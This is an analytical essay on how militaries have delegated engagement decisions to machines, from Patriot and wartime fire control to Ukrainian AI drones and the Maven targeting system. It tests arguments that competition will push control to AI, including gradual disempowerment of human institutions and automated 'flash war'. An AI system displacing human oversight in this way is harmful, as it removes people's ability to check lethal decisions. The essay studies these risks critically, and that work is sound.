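The air force dropped a less automated rival from the University of Michigan in May, three months before the test, so the test result cannot be the reason it chose MIT's design. Air Defense Command had preferred the Michigan design. The general who announced the decision said only that it was "for reasons which will not be enumerated here". Rozee's undergraduate thesis, *The Air Force Goes Digital* (2015), credits MIT's connections and lobbying more than the design's technical merits. Volmar argues more broadly that in large organisations, problems and solutions can arise separately and come together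 unpredictably.

The timing supports part of this argument. The government paid for better air defence because of Soviet weapons, and that defence needed some automation because aircraft had become faster. But neither development made SAGE the only possible choice, and MIT's influence probably helped decide which system the air force bought.

### Patriot and the decision to fire

Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that entered service in 1984, could take over more of the decision to fire than SAGE or NTDS. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

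A contractor's engineer said that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, and its users would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot worked lower down, where friendly aircraft flew and identification was harder. Its automatic mode gave the machine much the same freedom as the gunners at Antwerp had, but the sky had not necessarily been cleared of friendly aircraft first.

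The army first instructed Patriot crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews facing Iraqi Scud missiles had too little time to work through each engagement by hand. Afterwards the army came to trust the automatic mode, while reducing its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

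During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing their crews. By Hawley's count, these were two of only 11 Patriot engagements. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the rules allowed the unit to fire in self-defence.

After that, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. He did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the order let Patriot fire. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to the F-18.

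An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the army trained them to do. He had an interest in showing that his warning was right, but a senior member of the army's investigation told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

The two accidents do not prove that machines identify aircraft less reliably than people, since gunners off Sicily had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale with little automation. The loss of the F-18 is stronger evidence that human supervision can fail, because the officer could have prevented the launch but did not understand what his order would cause. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

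After the second accident, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers approved each engagement. A ballistic missile could arrive before the controllers could respond. The Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

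## What the wartime record implies for delegating decisions to AI

After the Patriot missile accidents of 2003, commanders took authority back from a machine. This fits poorly with an influential argument that competition will push states to hand more and more decisions to AI, whether or not anyone wants this.

### The competitive argument

Hendrycks (2023) gives an early version of this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In his hypothetical story, people check AI output carefully at first, then drop the checks "in the name of efficiency" as months or years pass without a correction. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to war. AI speeds up the fighting, leaving people less time to judge what is happening, so armed forces need more AI to keep up.

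Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extended the argument to whole societies. They expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind those that give AI more power. They think humanity could lose control of its institutions this way even if no AI system seized control.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

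1. Machines come to outperform people at a task.
2. Rivals will use those machines.
3. Those who keep people in the task will lose to those who don't.
4. Control therefore passes to machines, even where nobody wants it to.

### How the premises fare against the wartime cases

The first premise is true of some steps in the engagement chain and false of others. Machines did the arithmetic, followed steady echoes and timed bursts better than people could. They were poor at telling friends from enemies, and no predictor could calculate what a dodging pilot would do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Progress in fire control was interrupted in 1943, when prediction of evasive aircraft stalled, and the way around the problem was a missile that could turn in flight.

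However, a machine did not always have to be superior to be adopted. The US Army ordered the M-9 director even though tests showed it was no better than Sperry's predictors, because the army could get more directors that way. An army that urgently needs more machines can adopt one that is still unproven, which makes the competitive argument stronger than its first premise suggests.

The wartime record supports the second premise well. Britain, the United States and Germany mechanised much the same steps within a few years of each other. But fear of a rival also held some devices back. The RAF kept foil strips out of use for more than a year, and the Allies banned the proximity fuze over land, both because they thought Germany might benefit from seeing the devices.

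Enemies also changed the tasks that machines had to perform. Germany moved its V-1 launch sites, Japan turned to suicide attacks, and British bombers dropped foil that made most of Germany's radar useless over Hamburg. German night fighters recovered partly by searching for bombers by eye. A machine keeps its advantage only until the enemy changes its task, and people can then become more useful again.

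The evidence for the third premise is much weaker. People clearly became the bottleneck when there were too many targets or too little time, as when British crews plotted more than 20 raids by hand in 1948, or when Scud missiles left Patriot crews no time to work through each engagement. In other cases, keeping people involved reduced performance only slightly or not at all. The US Navy relied heavily on sailors who tracked aircraft by hand, yet its results against ordinary attacks at Okinawa were not far behind those of defences with the army's automatic equipment. In a surprise attack, one sailor using a Mark 51 could often get the guns firing sooner than the crew of the larger, more complex Mark 37.

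In the firing zone on the English coast, Hill took over the job of judging targets from the gunners. Authority moved up the chain of command rather than to the SCR-584 radar, and the decision was made earlier.

Patriot fits Hendrycks's account better. After 1991 the US Army came to trust the system's automatic mode while cutting its crews' training. A clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A system that makes a fatal mistake in 3 per cent of engagements has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 100 engagements without a fatal mistake. The record also covers only the conditions in which the system has been used, and success against V-1s was a poor guide to success against piloted aircraft.

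People who resisted naval computers faced removal by their own superiors well before any enemy could defeat them. A captain who refused to use the Naval Tactical Data System would probably have lost his command. Kulveit and colleagues expect competitors to displace those who resist automation, but an organisation's belief that it must automate can have the same effect, even if the belief is wrong.

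### Reasons to keep people in control

Several scholars of military technology doubt that competition pushes armed forces only toward delegating more decisions to machines. The historian David Mindell, who has written about wartime fire control, argues that automation tends to move human work instead of removing it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz stresses that armed forces want weapons that reliably do what commanders intend. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, argues that people and machines together often do better than either alone. He thinks this advantage could disappear when events move too fast for people, or when they lose contact with the machine.

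The wartime cases support Mindell's point, since radar created new jobs while motors replaced predictor crews. Kulveit and colleagues accept that earlier machines moved people into more complex work, but they say this happened because each machine automated something narrow. A calculator did arithmetic but left a person to decide what to calculate. If AI can also do the work that people would have moved into, the old pattern may end. The wartime machines were all narrow in this sense, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

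A human check can help a force win, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 enemy and 100 friendly aircraft fly near a port. Guns that fire automatically bring down 60 enemy aircraft and five friendly ones. If a person checks each target first, the guns bring down 50 enemy aircraft and one friendly one. Automatic fire therefore destroys ten more enemy aircraft and four more friendly ones, so it is better only if the force would give up one of its own aircraft to destroy two and a half of the enemy's. If only ten friendly aircraft are nearby, the extra friendly losses fall to 0.4 of an aircraft at the same rates, and automatic fire is better unless each friendly aircraft is worth more than 25 enemy ones. Hill made free fire worthwhile by keeping his own pilots away from the guns.

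*Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an article by a participant in Pentagon war games, gives the risk of hacking as a different reason to keep people involved. It traces the American preference for speed to John Boyd, an air force colonel who taught that a fighter pilot wins by observing, deciding and acting faster than the enemy. Boyd could take the pilot's loyalty for granted. But an attacker who hacks a network of automated weapons might turn all of them against their own side at once, whereas a human traitor does only local damage. The article argues that the present course is not inevitable, and recommends keeping some older, stand-alone equipment and training crews to navigate, communicate and fight without computers.

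That advice matches what the American observers saw in 1944, when crews needed telescopes because the radar had lost a low aircraft among ground echoes. But the article also concedes that forces must risk using highly automated systems where speed is critical. This is a large concession, because an enemy can choose the speed of its next attack.

### Ukraine

Ukraine has delegated the steering of attack drones to AI mainly because Russian jamming can break the radio link between pilot and drone. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Breaking Defense (2025) cites a think tank's estimate that AI raised the odds of a hit three- or fourfold. According to Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely on short-range drones in 2025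 and reached longer-range "middle strike" drones in 2026.

At Hamburg, jamming blinded the machines' sensors, so the defenders relied more on their eyes. In Ukraine, jamming has led people to rely more on machines, because it cuts the link between the operator and the machine. The Ukrainian case is the second of Scharre's exceptions and is good evidence for the third premise as it applies to steering.

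Letting a drone steer towards a chosen target is a modest delegation, much like letting the Mark 24 torpedo steer after an aircrew released it. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that drones with these abilities still needed guidance and analysis from an operator. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) explains, based on the defence ministry's description, that the middle-strike drones do more. An operator flies the drone to a designated area. The drone then works out its position by comparing roads and rivers with stored satellite images, searches its video for military equipment, marks a target and dives. Within the area a person has chosen, the drone selects the vehicle to attack, so it also takes over part of identification.

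Other accounts give people a larger role. Military Times' *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso* reports that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to left the final decision to strike to people. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the systems typically do not find, select and engage targets on their own. Practice may vary between drones and units, or the accounts may describe the same practice but differ on whether sending a drone into an area counts as the decision to strike.

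Russian crews have responded by painting zebra stripes on vehicles to confuse the recognition software, a cheap countermeasure like foil. The ministry says its system also checks surface texture and heat to detect decoys, much as German engineers used speed to distinguish bombers from foil.

Ukraine's newest interceptors, small drones that hunt other drones, divide the work more clearly. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes an operator who watches the tracks, selects a target and orders the engagement. The machine then flies to the target, confirms what it is, follows it and hits it. The ministry says that 95 per cent of the sequence is automatic, which is the machine's share of the work, not its success rate. The developer went from prototype to combat in less than a year, while the proximity fuze took more than two years from the navy's request.

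These interceptors are needed partly because their targets are fast. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* gives the speed of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drone as 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, which is about as fast as a V-1. Like the V-1 campaign, this contest has gone back and forth. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Ukraine began using interceptors on a large scale in the spring. Russia then raised its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's overall interception rate fell. By early December Ukraine was shooting down 80 per cent of the jet-powered drones, according to its commander-in-chief, who called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

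These figures come from one side in a war, and aircraft and other weapons also shot down many of the jets, so they do not measure what autonomy contributed. They do show two rivals forcing each other to adopt new machines within months. So far the interceptor's operator has kept the authority to attack and exercises it with one click.

### The Maven system and the Minab school

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used software at the opposite end of the engagement chain, to help select targets. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, an AI model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets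 on the first day. Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI tools helped pick targets but humans approved the strikes, according to Particle News.

On that first day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, inside a former Revolutionary Guard compound. More than 150 people died, 123 of them children, according to *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

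Early accounts of the strike on a school in Iran blamed people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said the compound had probably been on a list that analysts compiled over decades, and that nobody had acted on new walls and a separate entrance visible from above. Albergotti thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search would have found the school. Futurism relays a New York Times report that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data, which officials called "human error". According to The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but nobody read the note and the databases were not connected.

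Later reports described a larger role for AI. According to Vedomosti's summary, an internal Pentagon review blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believed that a person had still made the final decision. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

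Both sets of reports can be right. People probably put the error into the records, Maven may have passed it on as a recommendation, and a person then approved it. Checking Maven's suggestion against the database behind it would not reveal such an error, just as checking Sperry's M-7 predictor against the army's faulty firing tables would not reveal the errors in the tables.

Human review can also weaken as the number of suggested targets grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1 per cent of suggested targets are mistakes and reviewers catch nine out of ten of them. Of 1,000 suggestions, 10 are mistakes and one gets through. If the software makes 3,000 suggestions for the same reviewers, and the rush means they catch only half of the 30 mistakes, 15 get through. Albergotti's sources worried that reviewers might not keep pace or might approve targets under pressure. Reviewers would then have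 full formal authority but little practical control, like the officer whose order let Patriot fire.

Rivalry does not explain how little checking there was, because Iran was not gaining on the United States by checking its targets less carefully. Soon after taking office, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically cut back the Pentagon's office for preventing accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). He also complained that "stupid rules of engagement" interfered with winning. Hegseth acted on the belief that restraint loses wars, a crude form of the third premise.

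### American policy and the UN talks

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It allows weapons that select and attack targets by themselves if they pass a review.

The AI supplier Anthropic refused to license its models without restrictions because it considered them too unreliable for lethal decisions, Particle News reports. The refusal led to a public conflict with the Pentagon, which Gizmodo described as still unresolved in the weeks after the Minab strike. The commentator Brian Hudson cites a Reuters report that Palantir then had to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven. This is the clearest recent case of a party risking replacement because it resisted, although Anthropic risked losing a customer rather than a war.

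International talks have not produced a limit either. On 21 November 2026, a UN weapons conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) adds that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" and that the planned document has no settled legal status.

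The result fits the competitive argument, since the countries most active in developing the weapons want to avoid restrictions. It is weaker evidence that states in general cannot restrain themselves, because most countries at the talks supported work towards a treaty. The conference decides by consensus, so one objector could stop them. Activists quoted by ABC News say drones able to strike independently have appeared only in select instances so far.

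### What is alike and what is different

The closest similarity is time pressure. Crews had very little time to act against both the V-1 and the jet-powered drone, and in both cases the solution was to have a person decide what the machine may attack and let the machine do the rest.

The services have also returned to buying systems before fully testing them, as they did with the M-9 and the proximity fuze. American forces reportedly used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time in the Iran war. Yet Pentagon figures from 2024, quoted by Military Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. Maven may well have improved since. But a misidentified building can be a school, so its errors can do more harm than those of a fuze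 that failed half the time and mostly wasted shells.

Early choices can also be hard to undo. The M-9 kept the more accurate T-15 out of production. Software is easier to replace than a production line, but removing one company's model from Maven was still hard enough to make news. Forces also reorganize their operations around the machine. Hill moved the guns to the coast partly to suit their radar and fuzes. According to Albergotti, Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. The people who check its output have to work at that speed.

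The differences between wartime predictors and the drones' recognition software matter at least as much as the similarities. A predictor had one fixed function, and an engineer could compare its output with the correct answer for any course. The drones' software learned its function from examples, so nobody can list everything it will classify as a tank. Testers can measure how often it is right on images they already have, but the enemy will look for cases those images don't cover, such as a striped truck.

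Success was easier to measure in the 1940s, at least against the V-1, because defenders could count the bombs that got through. A list of targets has no measure that plain. A destroyed building looks like a success until somebody finds out what was inside, which can take months. Without a reliable count, commanders cannot tell whether keeping people in the task lowers their success rate, so they can keep believing whatever they already believed about the third premise.

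The largest difference between the wartime predictors and Maven is that Maven proposes targets, while a predictor only calculated how to aim at a target that a person had already chosen. A reviewer who rejects one of Maven's suggestions has to find a reason. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the programme behind Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review". The wartime cases offer almost no evidence about this risk, because people chose the targets.

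The wartime record also offers little evidence about how automated forces would react to each other. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of a "flash war", in which one side's automatic response sets off the other's before anyone can intervene. It compares this to the stock market crash of 2010, when trading programs amplified each other's reactions. The firing off Sicily shows that people can start a chain reaction too, though more slowly and over a smaller area than networked machines could.

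### The bias in choosing this precedent

Anti-aircraft fire control is a well-documented success from the winning side, so generalising from it is risky. The Allies' victory does not show that delegation wins wars, because Germany had mechanised much of the same work and lost, and the Allies had many other advantages, including far more factories. Since both sides automated, the outcome also cannot show what would have happened to a side that refused.

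Comparisons within the war are more useful because more of the conditions were the same. The proximity fuze outperformed the time fuze in every year the US Navy used both, which is good evidence that delegating the timing of the burst worked. But Wiener's predictor did no better than a simpler alternative, and most of the navy's fire control radars were never used in combat. Someone who studied only the SCR-584 and the proximity fuze would conclude that automation nearly always worked.

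The record is also biased because the most impressive results came against the V-1, which flew a steady course and could not evade fire. Few of the tasks that states might now give to AI are as easy.

Evidence about current systems is also skewed. Ukraine's defence ministry has more reason to publicise an interceptor that works than to describe those that failed. Disasters such as Minab get attention that strikes cancelled by a reviewer do not. Forces that kept people in a task and did just as well appear rarely in either the wartime or the current record, though they would be the strongest evidence against the third premise.
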